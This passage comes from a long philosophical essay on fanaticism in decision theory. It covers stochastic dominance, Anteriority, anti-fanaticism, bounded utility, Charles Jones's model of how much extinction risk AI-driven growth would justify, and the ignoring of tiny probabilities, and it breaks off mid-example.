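She might then accept a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion people over saving one person for certain. But suppose she refuses when both numbers are 1,000 times larger, and the choice is between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 trillion. The odds and the ratio between the prizes are the same in both choices. If she values each life as much as the last, it is hard to see why scale alone should reverse her answer.

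Alternatively, she might refuse the long shot no matter how small the sure good is. Then there must be two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, where no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial good at the higher one. A chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ people would be no better than an imperceptibly larger chance of sparing someone a headache. Wilkinson finds both answers more absurd than fanaticism. The first answer is less troubling for people who have an independent reason to think that scale matters, such as those who believe in bounded utility.

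### Distant galaxies and ancient history

Two further arguments depend on stochastic dominance. Prospect X stochastically dominates prospect Y if, for every level of value v,

P(X is at least as good as v) ≥ P(Y is at least as good as v)

and the first probability is strictly greater for at least one v. For instance, a coin toss that saves ten people on heads and five on tails dominates one that saves four on heads and nine on tails. The second does better if the coin lands tails, but the first is at least as likely to save any given number. The principle of stochastic dominance is that a rational person prefers the dominant prospect. Most decision theorists accept it, including many who reject expected value, because nothing about the possible results or their probabilities favours the other option.

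Beckstead and Thomas argue that, given this principle, a non-fanatic's choices will depend on events that she can't affect. *In Defense of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) illustrates the argument with small numbers and a 20% chance instead of a tiny one. The columns below are equally likely ways the world could be, and the entries are numbers of happy lives.

| | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
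| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe bet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot plus galaxy | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe bet plus galaxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The last two rows contain the same totals, except that the long shot has 1,000 where the safe bet has 5. The long shot therefore dominates once the galaxy's lives are included. Someone who would choose the safe bet if the galaxy were empty must choose the long shot if it is populated this way, even though her choice affects no one there. With more columns, the same construction works for any probability, however small.

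In this table, the galaxy is empty exactly when the long shot succeeds, which is suspiciously convenient. Wilkinson's version doesn't need this coincidence. He starts from an old objection to average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether someone should have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. To avoid this, we can adopt a rule Wilkinson calls Background Independence, under which adding the same known outcome to both options never changes their ranking.

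A non-fanatic who adopts the rule is still uncertain about the past. Wilkinson's example is the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less than they do about Egypt. If she is uncertain enough about how much welfare there was, and extreme totals are fairly probable, the long shot plus the unknown past dominates the safe bet plus the unknown past, so she must prefer the long shot. But she also knows that if she spent years studying the Indus Valley, she would stop preferring the long shot whatever she found, because the past would then be a known outcome and Background Independence would apply. Wilkinson thinks it is irrational to hold a preference that you know you would drop whatever you learned.

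### The same chances for everyone

Another argument for fanaticism starts from the people whose lives are at stake. Suppose two prospects give every possible person the same chances of the same kinds of life. It seems neither prospect can be better, because neither is better for anyone. Philosophers call this principle Anteriority.

Suppose the safe bet creates 100 happy people. Two alternatives depend on the roll of a four-sided die and involve four groups, A to D, each of 200 possible people who would be equally happy.

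| | Die shows 1 | Die shows 2 | Die shows 3 | Die shows 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 100 people | 100 people | 100 people | 100 people |
| Spread-out plan | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
| All-or-nothing plan | Groups A, B, C and D | nobody | nobody | nobody |

The spread-out plan is better than the safe bet, because it produces 200 people however the die lands. Each possible person has the same one-in-four chance of existing under the all-or-nothing plan, so by Anteriority the two plans are equally good. By transitivity, a one-in-four chance of 800 people is better than 100 people for certain. With a million groups and a million-sided die, the same reasoning implies that a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million people is better than 100 people for certain.

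The general argument assumes that adding enough happy lives to any outcome can make it better than any other. Some philosophers reject this because they think that no amount of happiness can outweigh certain kinds of suffering, or that populations of different sizes can't be compared. But many theories of value imply it, including some on which each additional life adds less value than the one before.

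Anteriority itself is easier to doubt. Suppose a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two spacecraft to carry a few survivors away. Design 1 works only if one theory of physics is true, Design 2 works only if a rival theory is true, and the two theories are equally likely. The first theory also implies that the universe contains millions of other civilisations, while the second implies that we are almost certainly alone. The same crew would fly either ship, and the choice changes no particular person's chances of any kind of life, so Anteriority requires indifference between the designs.

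Yet it seems reasonable to prefer Design 2, which makes it almost certain that some civilisation will survive somewhere. Someone who prefers it cares about how the world as a whole turns out, not only about each individual's chances. That concern also gives her a reason to prefer the spread-out plan, since the all-or-nothing plan will probably produce nobody. A defender of Anteriority can reply that she is mistaken in both cases, but then anyone who doesn't already judge prospects one person at a time has little reason to accept the argument.

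### A gamble better than anything it can pay

Fanatics have their own problem, because they must prefer some gambles to every one of their possible results. Suppose prize 1 is any good prize. If fanaticism is true, there is a prize 2 so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than prize 1 for sure, a prize 3 so good that a 1/8 chance of it is better than prize 2 for sure, and so on. Now suppose a gamble tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and awards prize n if that happens on toss n. For each prize, the gamble's chance of awarding the next one is already better than having that prize for sure, so fanatics must prefer the gamble to any prize it could award.

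This gamble offers a 1/4 chance of prize 2 and some prize in every other case, so it dominates a 1/4 chance of prize 2 and nothing otherwise. That simpler gamble is better than prize 1, so this one is too. By the same reasoning, it is better than every other prize. The construction generalises the St. Petersburg game without relying on expected values, so it also applies to fanatics who weigh risks in other ways.

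Such preferences can lead a fanatic to a result certainly worse than one she could have had. Suppose she maximises the expected number of lives saved and is considering three gambles. In each, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and n is the number of tosses.

| Gamble | Coin | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Better Blue | blue | 2ⁿ + 1 |
| Blue | blue | 2ⁿ |
| Green | green | 2ⁿ − 1 |

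1. She must first choose between Blue and Better Blue. If she takes Better Blue, she will see how the blue coin lands and can then give up her result in return for Green.
2. She knows that she would make the swap. Better Blue might save 9 people or 1,025, but Green has an infinite expected value, so she would prefer it to any number she saw.
3. Choosing Better Blue therefore means ending up with Green.
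4. Blue dominates Green, so she chooses Blue.
5. However the blue coin lands, Blue saves one person fewer than Better Blue would have saved.

She could have saved the extra person by taking Better Blue and keeping the result. One reply is that she should resolve at the start to keep it and stick to her plan. But when the time comes she will prefer Green, and it is not clear why an earlier decision should override a preference she still considers rational. A more promising reply is that nobody can always avoid such losses when a gamble has infinitely many possible results, so falling into the trap doesn't prove she is irrational. Even so, a theory of rational choice is less attractive if it leads to sure losses.

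### When the premises contradict each other

The coins also weaken Wilkinson's complaint about the Indus Valley. Before anyone tosses them, the fanatic prefers Blue to Green. But she knows that however many lives Blue turns out to save, she will prefer Green to that outcome. So she too has a preference that she would reverse whatever she learned. Russell uses this kind of case to prove that the principle behind Wilkinson's complaint and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism relies on both, so its premises can't all be true.

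The argument from the distant galaxy fails in a similar way. It relies on a principle called Separability, which holds that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when the same distant events, certain or uncertain, accompany both. Let W be the St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. Russell adds a separate bonus coin and two more gambles:

- X creates 1 life if the bonus coin lands heads and 2W − 1 lives if it lands tails.
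- Y creates 2W − 1 lives if the bonus coin lands heads and 1 life if it lands tails.

X has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of creating 3 and a 1/8 chance of creating 7. At each of these probabilities, W creates one more life, so W dominates X. It dominates Y for the same reason. Now put one gamble nearby and another in a distant galaxy. By Separability, two copies of W must be better than X and Y together. But however the coins land,

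X + Y = 1 + (2W − 1) = 2W

so X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. The premises imply that this outcome is better than itself.

Anteriority leads to a contradiction too. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Group 1 has good lives if the first toss is heads and bad lives otherwise. Group 2 exists only if the first toss is tails. Its members have good lives if the second toss is heads and bad lives otherwise, and there are enough of them for their good lives to outweigh group 1's bad ones. Later groups follow the same pattern. Whenever the coin lands heads, the latest group's good lives make the world better than it would have been without any of these people. If we swap good and bad lives throughout, and each group is large enough to outweigh the earlier ones in this version too, the world is always worse. But each possible person has the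 same chance of a good life and of a bad one in both versions, so Anteriority implies that the two versions are equally good.

A fanatic can respond by limiting these principles to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. Russell shows that this removes the contradiction between Separability and stochastic dominance, but the two still imply fanaticism if gains in one place can always make up for losses in another. He also finds that a weaker principle about learning, limited to questions with finitely many answers, can support fanaticism about gains or about losses when combined with Background Independence and a few other assumptions.

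Restricting a principle to finite cases is not always suspicious. The terms of the Pasadena game add up to different totals in different orders, and nobody gives up ordinary addition because of that. But Separability appealed to people because distant events seemed irrelevant to choices that can't affect them, and that reason doesn't depend on how many outcomes are possible. If Separability fails in infinite cases, it is less convincing in finite ones. Russell concludes that every consistent view is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them.

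### Why refusing every long shot leads in a circle

If fanaticism is irrational, perhaps rationality requires anti-fanaticism. In its modest form, this view holds only that some sure goods are better than a small enough chance of any prize. Tarsney objects that people seldom have to choose between a sure good and a small chance of a prize. A voter's candidate might win without her vote. Humanity might survive or suffer a catastrophe whatever a donor does, and her gift changes those probabilities very slightly. If she gives cash to poor families instead, she makes the world a little better whether or not the catastrophe happens.

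To resist long shots in such cases, an anti-fanatic needs a more general rule. There must be some improvement large enough, and some probability small enough, that she always prefers the sure improvement to shifting that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one, no matter how much better the second outcome is or how likely each outcome already was.

Tarsney proves that anyone who follows the general rule will have circular preferences. Suppose the improvement is saving 1,000 people, and pretend that 1/4 counts as a small probability. The table's four states are equally likely, and its entries give the number of people saved, in thousands.

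| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

To compare A with B, imagine a starting point that saves nobody in state 1 and 5,000 people in each of the others. B adds 1,000 people in every state. A adds 5,000 in state 1 and nothing in states 2 to 4, so it replaces a much worse outcome with a much better one, but only with probability 1/4. The anti-fanatic must prefer B. For the same reason, she prefers C to B, D to C and E to D. But she also prefers A to E, because A saves 5,000 people for certain and E saves only 4,000.

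If the anti-fanatic's threshold were one in a million, the table would need a million states and the circle a million trades. The proof assumes only that every outcome could be at least a little better, that a rational person prefers the better of two certain outcomes, and that rational preferences aren't circular. Her best reply is to reject the last assumption. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, her shortest circle might have 10¹⁵ steps, so nobody is likely to exploit it. Tarsney doesn't rule out this reply, but he considers accepting circular preferences a very serious drawback.

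### Letting people differ

Tarsney concludes that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should favour a view on which rationality requires neither fanaticism nor anti-fanaticism. In his 2023 paper, he gives no reason beyond that intuition to prefer this view to fanaticism. He has since gone further and defended constrained permissivism. On this view, unlimited fanaticism is irrational because of cases like the blue and green coins, and following the general anti-fanatical rule is irrational because of the circle. Between those extremes, a person may give tiny probabilities a lot of weight or very little. She may adopt a bounded utility function with its ceiling as high or as low as she likes, or leave some preferences incomplete.

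Incomplete preferences are familiar from everyday life. In Russell's example, someone choosing between a three-day hike in the mountains and a moving one-person show may not prefer either one to the other, even if the hike comes with a free sticker. If she had thought the two exactly equal, the sticker would have made her prefer the hike.

In the table above, a person with incomplete preferences might start with only one preference, for A over E. She may swap A for B, B for C and C for D, treating each choice as a preference that she will respect from then on. She must then refuse E, because she now ranks D at least as high as A, and she prefers A to E. She can behave like an anti-fanatic for three trades out of four or, in a longer sequence, for 999,999 out of a million.

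She may even rank any finite set of prospects with finite expected values exactly by those values. But no rational person can rank all five prospects in the table as the anti-fanatic does. With the coins, she must not take Better Blue while planning to swap every possible result for Green. There must be some results she might keep, though she doesn't have to decide in advance how large they are.

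The usual objection to incomplete preferences is that other people can exploit them. A woman who holds a ticket for the hike and the sticker might swap it for the show, since she prefers neither, and then swap the show for the hike alone, losing the sticker for nothing. Tarsney answers that rationality also applies to her plans. Once she gives up the hike with the sticker, she must intend not to accept the hike without it. She could still lose out by changing her mind, but so could someone with complete preferences.

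This answer works, but it makes her choices depend on her history. A newcomer who is offered only D and E may take either, while someone who has already traded her way from A to D must refuse E, although both face the same prospects. Permissivism also requires giving up both Anteriority and the common judgement that it is irrational to stake a wonderful future on a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance. It offers little guidance, since two donors with the same evidence and values may make opposite choices between a safe bet and a long shot without either necessarily making a mistake.

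### A boundary with no exact location

Barrett defends a different middle view, on which fanaticism is false and some probabilities are small enough to neglect, but no exact number separates them from the rest. He compares the devil's trades to removing grains of sand from a heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something less, but removing enough of them does. Likewise, 50,000 drops of 0.1% turn a serious chance into a negligible one, even though no single drop seems to.

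On this view, a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize is better as long as both chances are clearly big enough to matter, but a clearly negligible chance is never better than one that clearly matters. This fits what most people think about the first few trades and about the last ticket. In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, Barrett accepts timidity, but only around the blurred boundary. But a donor whose chance of success falls within the blur gets no definite answer, which leaves her in much the same position as under permissivism.

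Barrett also replies to the other arguments for fanaticism. He thinks the intuition against it grows stronger on reflection, because a fanatic who can't rule out infinite value would have to spend her life chasing tiny differences in its probability. He points out that Russell's gambles show that fanatics who accept stochastic dominance must reject Separability, so they can't criticize moderates for rejecting it.

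His preferred rule is to neglect tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference, compared with what would happen anyway. This suits the donor whose gift barely changes the risk of catastrophe, but it gives a bad result in Tarsney's table. A person who compares each trade with what she already holds, and neglects the one state in which she loses heavily, will trade all the way from A to E and save 4,000 people instead of 5,000. Barrett generally answers charges of inconsistency by saying that fanatics face nearly identical problems. The coins partly support him, but the fanatic is certain to lose only if a gamble has infinitely many possible prizes, while the moderate can be certain to lose with a finite number of ordinary ones.

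## Bounded utility: a ceiling on how much any outcome counts

A donor who wants firmer guidance than permissivism offers can keep ordinary expected utility theory and limit how much any outcome counts. A utility function u is bounded if there is some number M such that u(x) lies between −M and M for every outcome x. For gains, a simple example is

u(v) = v / (v + k)

where v is the number of lives saved and k is a positive number that the donor chooses. Utility is 0 when v is 0, reaches one half when v equals k, and then creeps towards 1 without getting there. If k is 10 billion, saving 10 billion people has a utility of 0.5 and saving 10¹⁶ has a utility of 0.999999. Saving 10⁵² instead adds only about another millionth. For losses, the mirror image of the formula gives a floor of −1.

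The ceiling may reflect a limit on value itself or only on how much value counts when a person takes risks.

### What the mugger can still get

With a ceiling of 1, an outcome with probability p can add at most p to expected utility. Bostrom's Pascal has a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ that the mugger will keep his promise, so no promise can add more than 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day. If he applies the formula to happy days and sets k at one million, the wallet has a utility of about 10⁻⁶. That is ten billion times the expected utility of the best possible promise, so he keeps the wallet.

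He would still give up something. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that a tiny chance of getting close to the ceiling is worth a small sacrifice, and that a mugger who kept coming back might extract it many times. Here each sacrifice is at most 10⁻¹⁰ of a happy day, or about nine microseconds.

But if Pascal sets k at 10²⁰, the wallet's utility falls to 10⁻²⁰. The promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is then worth about 99 times as much as the wallet, nearly the same ratio as without a ceiling, so he hands over the wallet.

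The donor has the same problem. Suppose she can save one person for certain or take a chance p of saving V people. When V and k are both large, she prefers the long shot if p is greater than about 1/V + 1/k. The table gives the smallest p she would accept.

| k | Prize of 10¹⁶ lives | Prize of 10⁵² lives |
|---|---|---|
| One million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
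| 10¹⁶ | 2 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| No ceiling | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10⁵² |

If she thinks $3,500 buys a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives, she funds the vitamin A if k is 10 billion and the AI research if k is 10¹⁶. She could choose a small k to avoid long shots, but that would make her very cautious about ordinary stakes. If k is one million, she would rather save a million people for certain than have an even chance of saving all eight billion people alive.

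She would face this choice with any formula. To prefer saving one person over every chance below p, however good the outcome, she needs a ceiling no higher than 1/p times the utility of saving that person.

### Why the axioms seem to require a ceiling

Decision theorists had a reason to bound utility long before anyone wrote about Pascal's mugging. In 1934 Karl Menger observed that if utility has no upper limit, someone can construct a version of the St. Petersburg game with infinite expected utility. Such a game conflicts with Continuity, one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory. Continuity implies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is worse than B.

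Kosonen sets out the conflict, which runs as follows.

1. Let A be Menger's game, B saving ten people for certain, and C saving nobody.
2. A has infinite expected utility, so it is better than B, and B is better than C.
3. A chance q of playing A, with C otherwise, has an expected utility of q × ∞ = ∞ for every q above zero.
4. This mixture is therefore better than B however small q is, which violates Continuity.

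Kenneth Arrow later derived a bound on utility from his own axioms, and Peter Fishburn showed that Leonard Savage's axioms also imply one. Bounded utility is therefore the orthodox view in decision theory, though many moral philosophers find it strange.

The proof needs a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes, so someone who applies the axioms only to gambles with finitely many prizes can keep unbounded utility. The axioms also don't determine how high the ceiling should be. A function with k at 10¹⁰⁰ satisfies Continuity, but if Pascal used it, he would still give up his wallet.

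With a ceiling, the St. Petersburg game has a modest value. Suppose it saves 2ⁿ people with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and k is 100. The expected utility is the sum of 1/(2ⁿ + 100) over all n, which is about 0.062, so the game is as good as saving between six and seven people for certain.

### Close to the ceiling

The devil's tickets show the drawback of a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas note that if people rank prospects by expected value, timidity is equivalent to an upper limit on value. Suppose the dying person applies the formula to years of life, with k at 100. She accepts the first five trades and holds a ticket for 100,000 years, which have a utility of 0.999001. The next trade would multiply her chance of getting the years by 0.999. Since utility can't exceed 1, the new ticket's expected utility is at most 0.999 times her current chance, while her present ticket's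 is 0.999001 times that chance. She therefore refuses the trade no matter how many years the devil offers.

Perhaps a person's extra years lose their value after the first 100,000. It is harder to believe that saving more people loses its value past some number. If k is 10 billion, a donor would rather save 10 trillion people for certain than have a 99.9% chance of saving any larger number.

Small harms can also outweigh enormous benefits. In one of Kosonen's examples, taken from Beckstead and Thomas, a coin toss decides between happy lives and headaches:

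- Option A creates many happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails.
- Option B creates far more happy lives on heads and gives two people headaches on tails.

Suppose a headache is a millionth as bad as a happy life is good, k is 10 billion, and A would create 10²⁸ happy lives. However many additional lives B would create, they add less than 10⁻¹⁸ to the utility of heads, while the second headache subtracts about 10⁻¹⁶ from the utility of tails. The donor must therefore choose A, giving up an even chance of any number of further happy lives to avoid an even chance of one more headache.

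The floor leads to a mirror-image result, in which an even chance of one more lollipop outweighs an even chance of vastly more miserable lives. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a floor, because additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. A defender could keep the ceiling and drop the floor, but that would protect her only from Bostrom's mugger, who promises happiness, and not from Yudkowsky's, who threatens to kill people.

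### How much good there is elsewhere

So far the formula has applied to the lives the donor saves. But if utility measures how good the world is, the formula should apply to the world's total value, including the past and any distant galaxies. How much a gain counts then depends on how much good there already is.

Another example in Kosonen's thesis turns on whether humanity's past was great or mediocre. Suppose a donor is 90% confident that it was great and contained as much good as 10¹³ happy lives. Otherwise, its good and bad cancelled out. She has two options, and k is again 10 billion:

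- The first creates a trillion happy lives if the past was great, and nothing otherwise.
- The second creates 100 million happy lives if the past was mediocre, and nothing otherwise.

If the past was great, the world is already so close to the ceiling that a trillion more lives add only 0.00009 to its utility. If it was mediocre, 100 million more lives add 0.0099. Multiplied by their probabilities, these gains are about 0.00008 for the first option and 0.00099 for the second. Because of events that ended before she was born, the donor must prefer a 10% chance of creating 100 million happy lives to a 90% chance of creating a trillion.

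She might go back to measuring only the difference she makes. This removes the past from the calculation but conflicts with stochastic dominance. Suppose that if she does nothing, the world will contain 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability, and k is 1. Plan P adds 1 unit in either case, so the total will be 1 or 11. Plan Q adds 12 units in the first case and subtracts 8 in the second, so the total will be 12 or 2. Q dominates P, but applying the formula to the differences gives P an expected utility of 0.5 and Q only about 0.02.

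A more ingenious escape is to change the formula to

u(v) = 1 − e^(−v/k)

which also has a ceiling of 1. If the world already contains a known amount of value b, every option's distance from the ceiling shrinks by the same factor, e^(−b/k), so the ranking never changes. The donor can then ignore the ancient Egyptians. She can't ignore the past in the example above, because there the payoffs depend on how the past went. This function also has no floor, and the weight it gives to a loss grows exponentially with the size of the loss, so a threat would move her even more than it moves someone who maximises expected value.

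Defenders of bounded utility can also cite Russell's coin example, which shows that anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must sometimes let distant events affect her choices. That makes the objection less damaging. But Russell's example requires gambles with infinitely many outcomes, whereas under bounded utility a single known fact about a distant place can be enough to reverse a choice between two ordinary gambles.

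### Better for no one and worse for someone

Total utilitarianism is the view that one population is better than another if it has more total well-being. Kosonen proves that anyone who combines this view with bounded utility will sometimes choose a prospect that is better for no one and worse for someone. This violates Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for some.

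The simplest cases involve people who care only about their expected well-being. Suppose 10 billion people could either each have a well-being of 1 for certain or let a single coin toss give all of them either 2.2 or 0. The toss is better for each person because it raises their expected well-being to 1.1. But if k is 10 billion, the certain option has a utility of 0.5, while the toss has an expected utility of about 0.34.

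This might only show that people should be more cautious about their own well-being, so Kosonen also considers a cautious person, Alice. Suppose she ranks her own prospects by the formula with k = 1. She can have a well-being of 1 for certain or toss a coin for 4 on heads and 0.8 on tails. She prefers the toss because its expected utility is 0.62, compared with 0.5 for the certain option. Now suppose there are other people whose lives also depend on the coin but not on Alice's choice.

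| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's total well-being | 100 | 0 |
| World's total if Alice plays safe | 101 | 1 |
| World's total if Alice gambles | 104 | 0.8 |
| Utility of the world if she plays safe | 0.9902 | 0.5 |
| Utility of the world if she gambles | 0.9905 | 0.4444 |

On heads, the world is so close to the ceiling that Alice's gain of 3 adds almost nothing to its utility, while on tails her loss of 0.2 counts in full. Playing safe therefore has the higher expected utility for the world (0.745 against 0.717), even though the gamble is better for Alice and affects no one else.

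This holds whatever Alice's attitude to risk. Suppose she faces an even chance of gaining or losing an amount d of well-being. If utility has a ceiling, then at some background total the gamble is worse for the world than refusing it, even if it is at least as good for Alice. Otherwise, from a total of 0 upwards, each further d would add at least as much utility as the one before. After n steps, utility would have risen by at least n times the first increase, so it could have no ceiling. By the same reasoning, if utility has a floor, then at some other total the gamble is better for the world, even if Alice has no reason to want it.

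The result fits a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. If each person's good and the overall good both obey the standard axioms, and Ex Ante Pareto holds, overall utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights and no limit on how many people might exist, that sum has no ceiling.

One response is to switch to average utilitarianism, since an average of bounded numbers is bounded. But on that view, adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. A defender of bounded utility can instead reject Ex Ante Pareto, perhaps for the same reason the second spacecraft design was attractive. Kosonen adds that ignoring small probabilities also violates Ex Ante Pareto, so the principle gives no reason to prefer that approach to bounded utility.

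### Fanaticism when the future already looks good

A ceiling on utility limits the appeal of a small chance of a wonderful outcome when the alternative is a sure good. Tarsney points out that the ceiling offers much less protection when the wonderful outcome is already likely.

Suppose k is 10 billion and the baseline risk of extinction, if the donor does nothing, is r. The future will contain 10¹⁶ good lives if humanity survives and none if it doesn't. The donor can either provide a benefit worth 1,000 lives, which counts whether or not humanity survives, or lower the risk by δ.

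- Lowering the risk adds about δ × 1, because survival takes the world from 0 to almost the ceiling.
- The benefit adds about 10⁻⁷ if humanity goes extinct and only about 10⁻¹⁹ if it survives, so its expected contribution is about 10⁻⁷ × r.

The donor therefore prefers to lower the risk whenever δ is more than about 10⁻⁷ × r. If the baseline risk is 10%, a reduction of one in 100 million is enough, and if it is one in 10,000, one in 100 billion is enough. The safer humanity already is, the smaller the reduction she will choose over saving 1,000 lives, because the benefit of saving them will almost certainly go to a world that is already near the ceiling.

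A donor who maximised expected lives would require a reduction of at least one in 10¹³, whatever the baseline risk. Once that risk is below one in a million, the donor with bounded utility accepts even smaller reductions, so the ceiling that was meant to make her less willing to take long shots has made her more willing.

The defender of bounded utility could avoid the result if some outcomes actually reached the ceiling. A large enough sure benefit would then raise every outcome to the ceiling, and no reduction in risk could be better. But she would have to say either that some outcome is the best possible or that a better outcome can fail to be preferable to a worse one even when both are certain, which Tarsney finds implausible. She can instead accept the result, since always favouring the sure benefit leads to his circle of preferences, but then she can't offer bounded utility as a general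 solution to fanaticism.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The height of a ceiling can also determine whether a dangerous technology is worth building. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a one-off risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI that makes it much richer. His ceiling applies to each person's utility from a year's consumption, not to the total value of the world, and he sets the utility of death at zero.

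Let c be a person's consumption as a multiple of today's US average. Jones compares utility functions that differ in their curvature, γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its importance:

- With γ = 1, u(c) = 6 + ln c, which has no ceiling.
- With γ = 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, which can never exceed 7.

The constants make a year of life today worth six times a year's consumption, in line with US estimates of about $250,000 and $40,000.

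If W₀ is society's total future utility without AI and W₁ is its total if AI arrives and everyone survives, a risk δ is acceptable when (1 − δ)W₁ is greater than W₀. The largest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − W₀ / W₁

For γ = 2, the total utility per person alive today is 7/d − 1/(d + g), where g is the growth rate of consumption and d is the rate at which future utility loses weight. Jones sets d at 2% a year (1% for deaths and 1% for discounting net of births). Without AI, consumption grows at 2%, so W₀ is 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, W₁ is about 341.7 and δ* is 4.9%. If AI makes consumption infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity, W₁ is still only 350 and δ* is 7.1%.

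The table gives his cut-offs, including cases where AI also halves the death rate and so raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Utility in the top row is almost logarithmic but has a ceiling of 106, compared with 7 and 6.5 in the other two rows. Today's utility is 6 in every row, so the top row's ceiling is distant enough that society behaves much as if there were none. With exactly logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for a singularity, a conclusion that Jones finds unappealing.

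A simpler model in the same paper produces a similar contrast. Each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, becoming 57% richer at a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, society shouldn't start using AI under either utility function.

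People with different incomes will also disagree. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average has a utility of 5. If her only alternative to a singularity were staying at that level forever, she should accept a risk of up to 2/7, or 29%, while someone at the average should accept only up to 1/7, or 14%.

These figures leave out the option of delaying AI to make it safer. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Anyone who thinks the 10% chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk.

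Longer lives raise the cut-offs so much because the ceiling doesn't apply to them. An extra year of life brings a full year's utility, however rich people already are. With γ = 2, halving the death rate reduces d to 1.5%, which raises W₁ under a singularity from 350 to about 467. Giving more weight to the future strengthens the effect. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the cut-off for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't raise life expectancy, because extinction then destroys more. If AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises to 91%.

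That last figure is partly due to assuming that births continue at the same rate, so fewer deaths mean permanently faster population growth. Jones therefore gives another example, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling every lifespan then doubles the population and total utility, so a utilitarian should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double lifespans.

A ceiling on the total would reverse that advice. If the future would contain 10¹⁶ lives' worth of good without AI and twice as much with it, a donor who applies v/(v + k) to the total, with k set to 10 billion, should accept a risk of at most one in two million.

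## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A donor who doesn't want to cap utility can instead refuse to act on possibilities that are too improbable. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the original St. Petersburg game, proposed this solution to it in 1714. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they add a great deal to the expectation. According to Wikipedia's article *Nicolausian discounting*, the philosopher Bradley Monton named the idea after him in 2019.

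Under this rule, a person keeps a small credence above zero but gives it no weight in decisions. Pascal can still have a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in the mugger's promise, as regularity allows, and ignore it when deciding whether to hand over his wallet. If the mugger then took him to the Seventh Dimension, Pascal's credence would rise in the normal way. Once it passed the threshold, he would have to take the promise into account.

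In the simplest version, a person drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1, and maximises expected utility as usual. Kosonen collects three proposed thresholds, which differ by a factor of up to 200 billion.

| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 18th century | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, which reasonable people ignore |
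| Condorcet, 18th century | 1 in 144,768 | The gap between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, which keeps nobody awake |
| Monton, 2019 | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row |

With Buffon's threshold, a player of the St. Petersburg game counts only the first 13 tosses and values the game at about $13, compared with about $50 under Monton's threshold.

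Monton thinks that everyone should discount small probabilities but that each person may choose the threshold, within reason (a threshold of one half would be irrational). In 2014, the philosopher Nicholas Smith had defended the weaker view that rationality permits discounting but doesn't require it, and that the threshold may vary with the situation. Smith wanted to give the Pasadena game a definite value. With Buffon's threshold, only 13 of the game's terms remain, and they add up to about 73 cents in any order.

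### A million tickets

These authors agree that people may ignore small probabilities, but it matters a great deal what the probabilities are probabilities of. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 1,000,000, all equally likely:

- Numbers up to 500,000 save nobody.
- Numbers from 500,001 to 999,999 save between 1 and 499,999 people, with a different total for each number.
- The number 1,000,000 saves 10¹⁶ people.

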